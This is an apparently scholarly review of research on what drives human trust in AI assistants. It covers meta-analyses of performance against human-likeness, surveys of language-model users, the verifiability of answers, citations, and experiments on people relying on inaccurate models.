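Trust also varies a lot between people who use similar systems. *Trustworthy enough?*, by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, reports on 51 interviews with 65 people about a virtual doctor that runs on a large language model. Some participants trusted it completely, others not at all, and many only under certain conditions. They differed in what they compared it with, how they thought it worked, which cues they noticed and how they used them. Interviews cannot measure the size of a correlation, but these suggest that researchers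 cannot measure cue use once and apply the result to everyone.

### Is trust between people a better comparison?

Assistants resemble human advisers more than alarms do. They give advice in conversation, and most people cannot check that advice, just as they cannot check what a doctor or a solicitor tells them. The research group behind the robot and automation meta-analyses has also pooled 338 studies of trust between people, published from 1974 to 2018, with 2,125 correlations and 60 experimental comparisons. People's judgements of another person's trustworthiness correlated at 0.41 with that person's expertise, 0.32 with reliability and 0.28 with performance. The correlation with physical appearance was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

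Looks therefore seem to matter little between people, as the older robot findings would predict, but character matters a lot. When people judged a supervisor, the supervisor's personality correlated with trust at 0.52, compared with 0.45 for performance and 0.57 for reliability. An earlier meta-analysis of trust at work by Colquitt and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 for ability, 0.63 for benevolence and 0.67 for integrity. Ability is not clearly ahead in these figures. If people trust assistants as they trust one another, the perception claim transfers, and the ranking claim becomes doubtful wherever people take an assistant's manner as a sign of its character.

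Transfer also depends on which human relationship is used for comparison. The research group suggests that trust in a subordinate is the best current comparison for automation, because automation usually takes the subordinate role, and expects more autonomous systems to be more like colleagues. Trust in subordinates correlated at 0.58 with reliability and at 0.38 with performance. An assistant fits that role when it formats a table, but it is closer to an adviser when it explains a tax rule to someone who doesn't know it. The figures for supervisors may be a better guide in that case, though a supervisor has power over someone and doesn't necessarily know more than they do.

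Research on trust between people cannot settle the accuracy claim. Most of the pooled studies measured trust by questionnaire, and none of the ten factors in the experimental comparisons was how often the other person was right. The nearest were experience and reputation. Only good reputation (d = 0.37) and closeness (d = 0.22) had effects distinguishable from zero. People also judge each other's motives, and it is unclear whether a user who asks about an assistant's motives is asking about the model or the company that sells it.

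### The reply that assistants are still tools

Those who think the findings transfer can answer that people use language models to get things done and judge them by results, as they judge any tool. When Hancock and colleagues moved from automation to robots, one option they described was to assume at first that trust in robots shares basic characteristics with trust in automation, and to allow for differences as evidence arrived. If we take the same approach to assistants, sceptics have to show that trust in them is different.

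The reply has some force, because people use assistants often. Someone who asks 300 questions and checks one answer in 20 has checked 15. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, there is only about a 4% chance that all 15 were right. Users also get information second-hand. Schlicker and colleagues describe how one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next, so a regulator's tests or a colleague's complaint can inform someone who has checked nothing. Participants in the virtual doctor interviews cared a lot about whether third parties had helped to develop and test the virtual doctor. Second-hand information can also be wrong. In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a man relies on a colleague's testimony that is unrelated to the system's accuracy.

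People care about the competence of something they treat as a tool, which is a good reason to expect the perception claim to transfer. But using something for a purpose does not let people see how competent it is. Most people who take dietary supplements, for example, cannot tell whether the supplements work. Users also check what is easy to check, so the 15 answers are more likely to be spreadsheet formulas than tax rules, and the accuracy claim is more likely to hold for the formulas.

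## Perceived competence in surveys and reviews since 2023

Perceived competence is how able a user believes a system to be. Researchers measure it by asking people how strongly they agree that the system is capable or does its job well. To measure accuracy, they have to compare the system's answers with correct ones. The paralegal who thought her assistant careless with legal text would rate its competence low whether it summarised 95 or 60 contracts in 100 correctly. User surveys can therefore support the claim about perception but cannot test the claim about accuracy.

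Researchers have several names for perceived competence. "Ability" comes from a model of trust between people by Mayer and colleagues, in which people judge others by their ability, benevolence (meaning well towards whoever trusts them) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). "Functionality" comes from a later model of trust in technology by McKnight and colleagues. "Perceived usefulness", the belief that a technology will make the user more effective, comes from the Technology Acceptance Model, which F. D. Davis proposed in 1989 to explain why people take up new technology. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is good at its job would probably score it highly on all three.

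### Where performance still comes out ahead

The best recent evidence for the old ranking comes from research on AI assistants that converse in text or speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 papers with 106 effect sizes and 44,803 participants. They searched English and Chinese databases for work published from 2015 to July 2024. Trust correlated with product performance at 0.43, with perceived usefulness at 0.42 and with human-likeness at 0.28.

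How strongly performance and human-likeness correlated with trust depended on what people used the assistant for. In practical settings such as healthcare and finance, the correlation was 0.58 for performance and 0.16 for human-likeness. In settings that Zhang and colleagues classed as hedonic, such as shopping and household assistants, human-likeness had the higher correlation, at 0.35 against 0.29 for performance. Older studies mostly gave people a task, such as flying an aircraft or spotting a deception, and their ranking, with performance first, reappears where people use assistants for practical tasks. Performance also led human-likeness by more in Eastern samples (0.49 to 0.35) than in Western ones (0.23 to 0.18).

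Human-likeness in these papers mostly meant appearance, such as an avatar or the sound of a voice. Zhang and colleagues treat social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social being, as a separate factor, and it correlated with trust at 0.44. Social influence, the extent to which other people's opinions encourage someone to use the assistant, correlated with trust at 0.45. Performance had a clearly stronger correlation with trust than appearance did, but about the same correlation as social presence, which is closer to what users of a text assistant experience as its manner.

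Some of these correlations are approximations. When a paper gave only a coefficient from a statistical model, Zhang and colleagues converted it with a formula that turns a coefficient of 0.40 into a correlation of 0.44. Such a coefficient holds the model's other factors constant, so its size depends on which factors the researchers included. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare generative assistants with older ones, although "generative AI" was one of their search terms, so a voice assistant from 2017 and ChatGPT can contribute to the same average.

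### Perceived ability and performance give different rankings

*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 592 effect sizes from 104 articles, covering AI of every kind. Yu corrected the correlations for measurement error because noisy questionnaires make relationships look weaker than they are.

| Factor | Studies | Corrected correlation with trust (95% interval) |
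| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived ability | 8 | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) |
| Attitude to technology | 8 | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.93) |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65) |
| Information quality | 23 | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) |
| Human-likeness | 27 | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.42) |
| Interaction quality | 11 | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) |
| Perceived benevolence | 6 | 0.27 (0.13 to 0.41) |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) |
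| Performance | 68 | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |
| Perceived integrity | 12 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |

Perceived ability has the highest correlation with trust in the table, well above perceived benevolence and integrity. In the meta-analysis of trust at work by Colquitt and colleagues, the same three judgements about people had nearly equal correlations. The difference suggests that people judge AI more as a tool than as a colleague, which supports the view that the older findings transfer. The comparison rests on few studies, though, and only eight of them measured ability.

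Yet performance, with 68 studies, comes near the bottom of the same table, below human-likeness. The intervals for performance and human-likeness overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain, but the gap between ability and performance is clear. Ability is always a user's belief, whereas Yu's performance category combines accuracy, system quality, ease of use and perceived usefulness. Like the 2011 category, it therefore mixes users' beliefs with facts about the system, some of them set by experimenters.

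Yu also separated the studies by design. Performance correlated with trust at 0.36 in 38 correlational studies and at 0.15 in 29 experimental ones. The intervals do not overlap, but the difference was not significant when tested directly in a regression, so the drop is only suggestive. A correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found in experiments with robots. Experimenters may have varied performance less in the newer studies, or participants may have noticed the variation less.

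The formula from the lens model gives a rough idea of how much people noticed differences in performance. If accuracy affects trust only through perceived accuracy, dividing the correlation between performance and trust (0.15) by the correlation between perceived ability and trust (0.70) gives a correlation of about 0.21 between how well a system performed and how able people thought it was. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different studies and some of the performance factors in the experimental studies were probably ratings too.

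Here are the newer averages beside the ones from 2011. The figures from Yu are uncorrected, and the robot experiments are converted from d.

| Analysis | Performance | Attributes or human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, correlational studies | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Hancock and colleagues, robots, experiments | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Yu, all AI | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all assistants | 0.43 | 0.28 |
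| Zhang and colleagues, practical uses | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic uses | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Human-likeness has a correlation of nearly 0.3 in both newer analyses, up from 0.03 in 2011, which is the most consistent change in the table. The figures for performance vary more between analyses, from 0.23 to 0.43, and probably depend on what each analyst counted. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that both kinds of factor matter.

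Yu also tested whether trust depends on different things for robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and algorithms embedded in other software with no visible identity. A user's general attitude to AI correlated with trust at 0.77 for robots (in only three small studies), 0.28 for virtual agents and 0.12 for embedded algorithms. Previous experience with AI correlated with trust at 0.39 for virtual agents and 0.09 for embedded algorithms. Trust therefore seems to depend more on users' attitudes and experience when the system has a visible identity. Yu lists only the relationships that differed meaningfully between forms, and neither performance nor human-likeness is among them, which is mild evidence that performance matters about as much for a chatbot as for a plain algorithm.

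To check whether the findings were going out of date, Yu tested whether correlations changed with a study's year of publication. They did for transparency, social influence, task risk and one personality trait, but not detectably for performance or human-likeness. However, Yu's search ended in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, and Yu notes that the data predate most academic research on generative AI. The lack of a detectable trend is therefore weak evidence about what happened afterwards. The results for performance also show a statistical pattern that often appears when small studies report larger effects than big ones, so even the 0.24 may be a little high.

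### Acceptance instead of trust

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 61 publications, covering more than 119,000 people. They asked whether people accept AI in place of a human, and found a small reluctance that has been shrinking. Capability, role, breadth of expertise and human-likeness were among the characteristics that significantly affected acceptance. Capability and human-likeness also matter in the meta-analyses of trust.

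This result supports the old finding less than it seems to, because Li and colleagues count positive beliefs about an AI's capability or reliability as part of acceptance. If an experimenter describes one AI as more capable than another and participants then rate it as more capable, that counts as greater acceptance, even if they are no more willing to use it. Acceptance also differs from trust, since a person may accept an automated phone line to avoid an hour on hold.

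Li and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, with 442 effect sizes from 163 studies. It explains people's preference between AI and humans by how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the task needs personal treatment. Perceived capability is again central, but here it competes with the perceived need for personal treatment rather than with appearance or manner. Someone may believe that an AI diagnoses rashes better than a doctor and still want a doctor because they think their own case is unusual.

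### How much of the research concerns language models

Recent systematic reviews include few studies that could have tested current assistants. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for work published before December 2023 and reviewed 45 articles out of 1,283 records, without pooling their results. The systems studied include virtual assistants, chatbots, medical AI, robots and tools that detect spam reviews. The search window closed about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and journals take months to publish, so few of these studies are likely to have tested a system like it.

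Aquilino and colleagues included only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire of several items, because such scales are more reliable than single questions. This suits a review of measurement but excludes studies that measured only what people did. They mainly distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds. They suggest that affective trust may matter more for systems with human-like features and regular use, and cognitive trust more where the stakes are high. Both conditions can apply to one assistant, since a person may chat with it every evening and also ask it about chest pain. The review identifies a gap in measurement because researchers have used many definitions and scales without adapting them to how people interact with AI.

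In one study in their review, Cheng and colleagues examined how three human-like attributes of customer-service chatbots affected trust, and perceived competence had the largest effect. Hancock and colleagues would probably have classified competence as performance, so the result could count as evidence for either performance or attributes, depending on which scheme is used.

Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles on chatbots alone. They grouped the predictors of trust into user, machine, interaction, social and context factors, and found that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently. They call for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Such studies are particularly important for perceived competence, because a single survey cannot show whether people revise their beliefs after an assistant misleads them, or whether they ever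 find out that they were misled.

*The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a scoping review of 57 studies for the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, sorts the antecedents of trust into user-based, context-based and dynamic factors. It also identifies cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive bases of trust. Performance is not a separate category. Trust based on institutions or passed on from someone else would not require a user to judge the assistant's competence. For example, a teacher may trust an assistant because her school approved it. None of the three reviews estimates how strongly each factor affects trust, so they show which factors researchers have studied but cannot support or refute the old ranking.

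### Surveys of language-model users

Surveys specifically about language models are more up to date, though most are small or sample only one group. Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, surveyed 229 undergraduates at the University of Florida in autumn 2024. The students first watched a short video about ChatGPT, and about 90% had used an AI chatbot before. The survey measured "human-like" trust (ability, benevolence and integrity) and "system-like" trust (functionality, helpfulness and reliability).

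Pitts and Motamedi found that human-like trust was a stronger influence than system-like trust only on students' willingness to depend on the chatbot (coefficients of 0.54 and 0.38). System-like trust better predicted how useful students found the chatbot and whether they intended to use it. Human-like trust had almost no separate effect on intention to use (0.06, not significant). Pitts and Motamedi had expected human-like trust to be the stronger influence on everything they measured, because chatbots converse like people.

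The comparison does not separate competence from character, although its result appears to favor competence. Ability, which is part of human-like trust, and functionality, which is part of system-like trust, are both beliefs about competence. The two kinds of trust also correlated at 0.82. That makes the margin of error around each coefficient about 1.8 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so small differences between the coefficients mean little.

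De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a trust scale for language models in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*. They gave eight draft statements to 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used a language model, and ended with six statements in two groups. They call one group "closeness", the affective side of trust, and the other "reliance", the cognitive side. Reliance here means a self-reported attitude rather than behaviour, the word's usual meaning. In the first analysis the two groups correlated at 0.77. The statistical results were inconclusive on whether the statements measured one thing or two, and De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because theory distinguishes cognitive from affective trust. The final scale fitted the answers of a separate subsample well.

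People who had never used a language model reported less trust than users did. Using one may raise trust, or people who already trust the technology may be more likely to try it. Neither this survey nor the one in Florida recorded whether the answers people had received were correct.

### When one questionnaire measures both

People who rate an assistant's competence and then, a minute later, their trust in it will give related answers for reasons other than the effect of competence on trust. Some people give high ratings throughout. Others are in a good mood, like the product, or want to seem consistent. Psychologists call this common method bias, and it raises the correlation between any two ratings from the same questionnaire.

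Its size is easy to estimate if we assume that a share m of the variation in both ratings comes from a person's answering style, and that style is unrelated to what they believe. Then

observed correlation = (1 − m) × true correlation + m

If the true correlation is 0.4 and style accounts for 20% of the variation, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52. Yu reports an uncorrected correlation of 0.64 for perceived ability. If style accounted for 20% of the variation, the true correlation would be 0.55, and if it accounted for 50%, the true correlation would be 0.28. The true correlation would be zero only if style accounted for 64% of the variation, which is implausible, so the bias weakens the perception claim but does not refute it.

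Answering style cannot easily explain why competence ranks above human-likeness either. If it raised every rating equally, it would shrink the gaps between factors. With the same 20% share, the 0.29 for human-likeness would fall to 0.11, which puts it further behind ability than before. (Some of the studies of human-likeness were experiments, so this correction is too harsh for them.)

Questions about competence overlap with questions about trust, which gives competence an advantage that human-likeness does not have. In Yu, a typical statement for ability is that the AI is very capable and proficient, and a typical statement for trust, from a scale of cognitive trust, is that the AI approaches the task with professionalism and dedication. Anyone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, because both praise the quality of the AI's work.

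The overlap can be serious, as it was in the Florida survey. Researchers often check whether two scales measure different things by testing whether each correlates more strongly with its own questions than with the other scale. System-like trust had an average correlation of about 0.78 with its own questions, but 0.82 with human-like trust and 0.84 with perceived usefulness. Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge that the two kinds of trust may overlap. By the same test, the students' answers also did not distinguish trusting the chatbot as a system from finding it useful. A high correlation between competence and trust is unsurprising in data like these, and it does not show that one leads to the other.

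Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample for trust, distrust and the grounds for each, and the researchers used language models to label the rest. Competence, reliability and familiarity were the most common grounds, and personal experience was the most common reason people gave. The writers were not answering a questionnaire with a list of qualities to rate, so survey wording does not explain the prominence of competence. The labels are somewhat noisy, because annotators agreed only moderately on whether a post expressed trust, and Reddit users are not typical of the public.

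The example posts also show what people mean by competence. In one that the annotators labelled as trust, a student is delighted that ChatGPT makes physics much easier to learn, but does not say whether the physics was right. In another, the writer enjoys ChatGPT's manner when it explains technical matters as though advising a medieval noble. In two posts labelled as distrust, users complain that GPT-4 was slow, returned errors or stopped following instructions, all faults that any user can see.

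Neither ratings nor posts measure accuracy. In one experiment in the review by Aquilino and colleagues, participants who received no information about an AI's performance trusted it more than those who did, however the researchers framed the information. This suggests that people can rate a system highly with little evidence, perhaps because they assume it is competent until they see figures that make them think about its mistakes.

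### Whether the belief is what matters

Supporters of the survey research can reply that an assistant's accuracy does not directly affect anyone's decision to use it. A lawyer decides based on what she thinks the assistant can do, even if she underestimates it. On this view, predicting who will adopt assistants requires measuring beliefs, and the relevant part of the old finding is its claim about perception.

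Zhang and colleagues found that trust correlated with intention to use an assistant at 0.41, and at 0.49 in practical settings. In the Florida survey, system-like trust predicted intention to use the chatbot, but human-like trust did not. Intentions were measured in the same questionnaires as trust, however, so the shared-method objection also applies here.

The link weakens when researchers measure what people do, so beliefs about competence guide use only loosely. In Yu's data, trust as an attitude correlated with intention at 0.40 but with behaviour at 0.26, with an interval for behaviour of 0.04 to 0.48. At 0.26, reported trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. Performance correlated with trust at 0.28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and at 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour, although a regression did not find that difference significant. Workload,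 habit or the lack of an alternative may explain some of the remaining variation, as they did for the paralegal.

Predicting whether people use assistants is also different from finding out whether they use them well. Yu found four effect sizes, from two articles, relating trust in an AI to success on a task people did with its help, and the average correlation was −0.38. In one of the experiments, by Bucinca and colleagues, participants designed meals with advice from an AI, and those who trusted it more followed more of its wrong predictions and did worse. Two articles are too few for a general conclusion, and the result depends on how often the AI was wrong. If it had nearly always been right, the same trust would probably have raised participants' scores.

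## Verifiability: trusting answers the user cannot check

Users' trust can follow an assistant's accuracy only if they can find out how accurate it is. Verifiability is how easily a given user can find out whether a given answer is right. It depends on whether the user knows enough to check the answer, whether checking takes little effort compared with what the answer is worth, and whether the user later learns the outcome. Users who know enough and can check with little effort can do so before acting on an answer. Learning the outcome can correct a user who checked nothing, but only after they have acted.

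A system is transparent if its makers disclose how it works, and explainable if it can give an understandable account of how it reached an answer. Being able to download and inspect an open model doesn't help a patient tell whether its diagnosis is right. A user can easily test a spreadsheet formula from a closed model on a row whose total they already know, even if the model gives no explanation. An explanation makes an answer more verifiable only if it contains something the user can confirm, such as a page number or a step of arithmetic.

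### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. A driver whose mechanic replaces a part has a working car afterwards but may never learn whether the old part needed replacing. The same classification can be applied to an assistant's answers, with acting on an answer taking the place of buying.

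| Answer | Can the user check it before acting? | Does the outcome become known? | Closest kind of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code snippet | Yes, by running it on a test case | Usually, though a security flaw may stay hidden | Search |
| Recipe | Only if the user is an experienced cook | Yes, at dinner | Experience |
| Legal citation | Yes, with access to a legal database | Only if someone else looks it up | Search for a lawyer, credence for most clients |
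| Diagnosis | Rarely | Often not, since many illnesses pass without treatment | Credence |

The category depends on the user as well as the answer. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes and check whether it supports the argument, while her client may not know where to look. The category also depends on how much time the user has. The paralegal could check a contract summary by reading the contract, but not in ten minutes. Some answers belong to two categories. People learn how a recipe tastes by cooking it, but its advice on how long to keep cooked rice is closer to a credence good, because most people who keep rice too long don't fall ill.

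### Two assistants, one year

Suppose two similar people each use an assistant for a year. One assistant is right 70% of the time and the other 95%, and neither user ever learns whether an answer was right. Their trust could still differ if the less accurate assistant's answers showed signs of being unreliable.

An inaccurate assistant might contradict itself. If each attempt were independent and wrong answers never matched, an assistant that is right 70% of the time would give the same answer to a repeated question about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), and one that is right 95% of the time would do so about nine times in ten (0.95² = 0.90). But people seldom ask the same question twice, and an assistant that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it.

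It might also clash with what the user already believes. Take questions with two possible answers. If the user's own opinion is right with probability q and the assistant is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Replacing the 70% assistant with the 95% one therefore raises agreement by (2q − 1) × 0.25. A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with the worse assistant on 66% of questions and with the better one on 86%, a difference that is easy to notice over a year. A user who is right 60% of the time would agree on 54% and 59%, and would need to keep an exact count over about 1,500 questions with each assistant to detect the gap reliably. A user who is guessing would agree with each assistant half the time. Users can therefore judge an assistant by its agreement with them only on subjects they already know, where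 they need it least.

Otherwise their trust could differ because of what other people report or because of the assistants' manner, and the more accurate assistant does not necessarily have the more convincing manner. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy met the less truthful version of the model, yet they rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. However, the model's instructions allowed it to lie, and most people do not encounter assistants under such instructions.

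### When people learn the outcome

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people need to learn if an assistant's answers were right before their reliance on it follows its accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In every group it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not infer its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

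In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. Students who were only guessing would have switched about 40% of the time. Feedback therefore made reliance follow accuracy, but only loosely, since most students still switched when the model had always been wrong.

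In the second experiment, 128 other students did the same without seeing the correct answers, and the accurate model lost its advantage. In their summary, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback people adopted the accurate model's answer 67% of the time and the inaccurate model's 21% of the time. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, which they treat as no real difference. The 21% is far below the 61% in the first experiment, probably in part because the later experiments ended with a question that participants felt confident about.

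A third experiment replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint stating the model's answer. A good track record helped the hint about as much as the conversation. This suggests that people who see outcomes simply learn to associate a source with being right, much as users of an alarm or a decision aid would. In this respect, the older findings transfer well to language models.

Students' attitudes followed the model's accuracy less closely than their reliance did. With feedback, they rated the reliability of the always-right model at 4.1 out of 7, the half-right model at 3.9 and the always-wrong model at 2.5. They rated the half-right model nearly as reliable as the always-right one even though they knew it made more mistakes, rating how often it was wrong at 4.6 against 3.0. The participants were students in a single session, and the model was trying to persuade them. An ordinary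 assistant might express doubt on questions it is likely to get wrong, giving users a clue these students did not have. On the other hand, the assistants people would choose from differ much less in accuracy than the always-right and always-wrong models, and without feedback the students' reliance did not reflect even that larger difference.

Outcomes outside a laboratory are rarely so prompt and clear. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's help, and that many historical or personal questions are never settled.

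### Answers that people could check but don't

Low verifiability cannot explain every missed error, because people also miss errors in answers they could check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either ordinary web search or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. Those with the tool took about half as long per choice (1.6 minutes against 3.4) and were about as accurate on the first four choices. The researchers had picked the fifth choice because the model tended to report the wrong cargo space for one of the cars. On that choice, 47% of those using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using web search.

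Both groups nevertheless rated the reliability of their results equally highly. The equal ratings alone are weak evidence that people missed the mistake, because someone who noticed it might still have given a high rating to a tool that was right four times out of five. Their behavior is better evidence. Of the 30 who asked the model a single question on the last choice, 23 received a wrong answer, and all 23 acted on it. The cargo space of a car is a search good, and another query would have taken seconds, but nothing in the answer gave them a reason to check.

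In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on an older model, GPT-3, and two of the three groups saw figures in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the choice where the model tended to err, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and 53% to 58% with it. Among people whose first question had compared the two cars in full, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. The researchers had arranged for later queries to return correct figures, so a second question helped more than it would in ordinary use. Although highlighting improved decisions, ratings of reliability did not differ significantly between the groups, which is another reason not to infer reliance from questionnaires.

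Users can also check an answer against source material, which takes longer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and another saw a short verdict with reasons from GPT-3.5, which was right 78% of the time.

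| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Model's verdict and reasons | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read the model's verdict needed about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. They spent about as long on wrong verdicts as on right ones, and many explained that the text looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. When they did reject a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, one of the few clues that needs no outside knowledge. Showing a further group both the passages and the verdict did not reliably protect them from the model's mistakes. When the verdict was wrong, they got 43% right, worse than the group with passages alone, although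 the difference could be chance.

By these figures, whether relying on the model makes sense depends on its accuracy, a. If people keep following it at the same rates, those who read the verdict will be right 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) of the time, and those who read the passages 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a). The two are equal when a is about 0.70. On such claims, the 95% assistant from the thought experiment would be much better than reading the sources, while the 70% assistant would only save time. A user who never learned the outcomes could not tell which assistant they had.

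### Citations

Many assistants now attach links to their answers, which should make checking easier. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken from the top web search results for the answer, while others saw unrelated citations from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

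Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, and both gains over no citations were less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In a regression that separated relevant from random citations, relevant ones raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is weak. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval for the effect of random citations of about −0.06 to 0.31, which includes zero. That interval is too narrow, because the regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

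Participants looked at the address behind a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, and without looking they could not tell a random citation from a relevant one. When they did inspect a random citation, trust in the answer averaged 7.55, well under a point below the average for answers with relevant citations. A drop of that size on a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by less than 0.1, but the average with random citations was 0.27 lower. The people who received random citations may have been less trusting. It is safer to conclude that the mere presence of a citation raises trust a little, and that the study cannot show how much its relevance matters.

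People who inspected citations gave lower trust ratings. They chose whether to inspect them, so their doubt may have come before the checking or resulted from it. Ding and colleagues prefer the first explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The checking was also superficial, because an address shows whether a source looks plausible but not whether it supports the answer. People who had inspected a random citation did not trust later answers any less.

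### Does performance matter more where users are unsure?

One meta-analysis seems to show that the older finding holds best in the conditions that assistants create. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) pooled 21 robot studies published between 2011 and 2020. They sorted the studies by what made the user vulnerable, meaning open to harm if their trust was misplaced. After removing four extreme results, they found an overall effect on trust of g = 0.33.

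| What makes the user vulnerable | Studies | g (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relying on a robot without knowing how competent it is | 7 | 0.49 (0.13) |
| Giving a robot personal information | 4 | 0.26 (0.20) |
| Risking money in an economic game | 5 | 0.26 (0.14) |
| Working close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 (0.29) |

They conclude that researchers who want to build trust should focus on improving performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. Someone asking an assistant about a rash is unsure in much the same way, so the conclusion appears to support applying the older findings to assistants.

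The data do not support it. Only the 0.49 is clearly above zero, but a test found no significant difference among the four categories (p = 0.53). More importantly, the label "performance" describes the situation in these studies, not what the experimenters varied. Most of the 13 effects that McKenna and colleagues list in the category compare robots that differed in voice, gaze, dialogue or physical form. In one study, a robot that made remarks expressing vulnerability during a game gained more trust than one that made neutral remarks (g = 0.81). The effect that came closest to performance compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not, and it was among the four extreme results that the researchers removed.

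The 0.49 is therefore mainly an average effect of manner and form on people who do not know how competent a robot is. It is almost the same as the 0.47 that Hancock and colleagues found for attributes in their experiments. If the result transfers to assistants, it suggests that manner matters when competence is uncertain, which limits the ranking claim instead of supporting it. It is weak evidence about the accuracy claim, since hardly any of the experiments varied accuracy. Being unsure also differs from being unable to find out, because a person can watch a robot drop a box and may then quickly change their mind, while a patient who is unsure about a diagnosis may stay unsure.

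### Learning over months

People who think the older findings still hold can reply that all these experiments were short. Participants had five conversations, made a handful of choices or asked ten questions, whereas people use assistants for years and discover some of the mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, describes trust as a loop in which users decide whether to trust an answer, act on it, evaluate the result and adjust, becoming better at using the system critically with each round. The study adds intuition to the factors that shape trust, which suggests that users judge answers partly without evidence from outcomes.

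Even ten known outcomes in a year would usually be enough to tell the 95% assistant from the 70% one. People also seem able to learn that quickly, since students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues already treated accurate and inaccurate models differently after four rounds of feedback. Jones and colleagues also cite studies in which people adjusted to a human adviser's quality with no feedback at all, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. The formula for agreement predicts this for users who know the subject.

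Those ten outcomes are unlikely to be a fair sample, because users mostly find out whether an answer was right when it is easy to check. People who already trust the assistant also learn about its accuracy more slowly. Someone who doubts the 70% assistant and checks one answer in five will find about six errors per 100 answers, while someone who trusts it and checks one in 50 will find fewer than one. This matters because trust appears to start high. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the model was mostly high from the beginning and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

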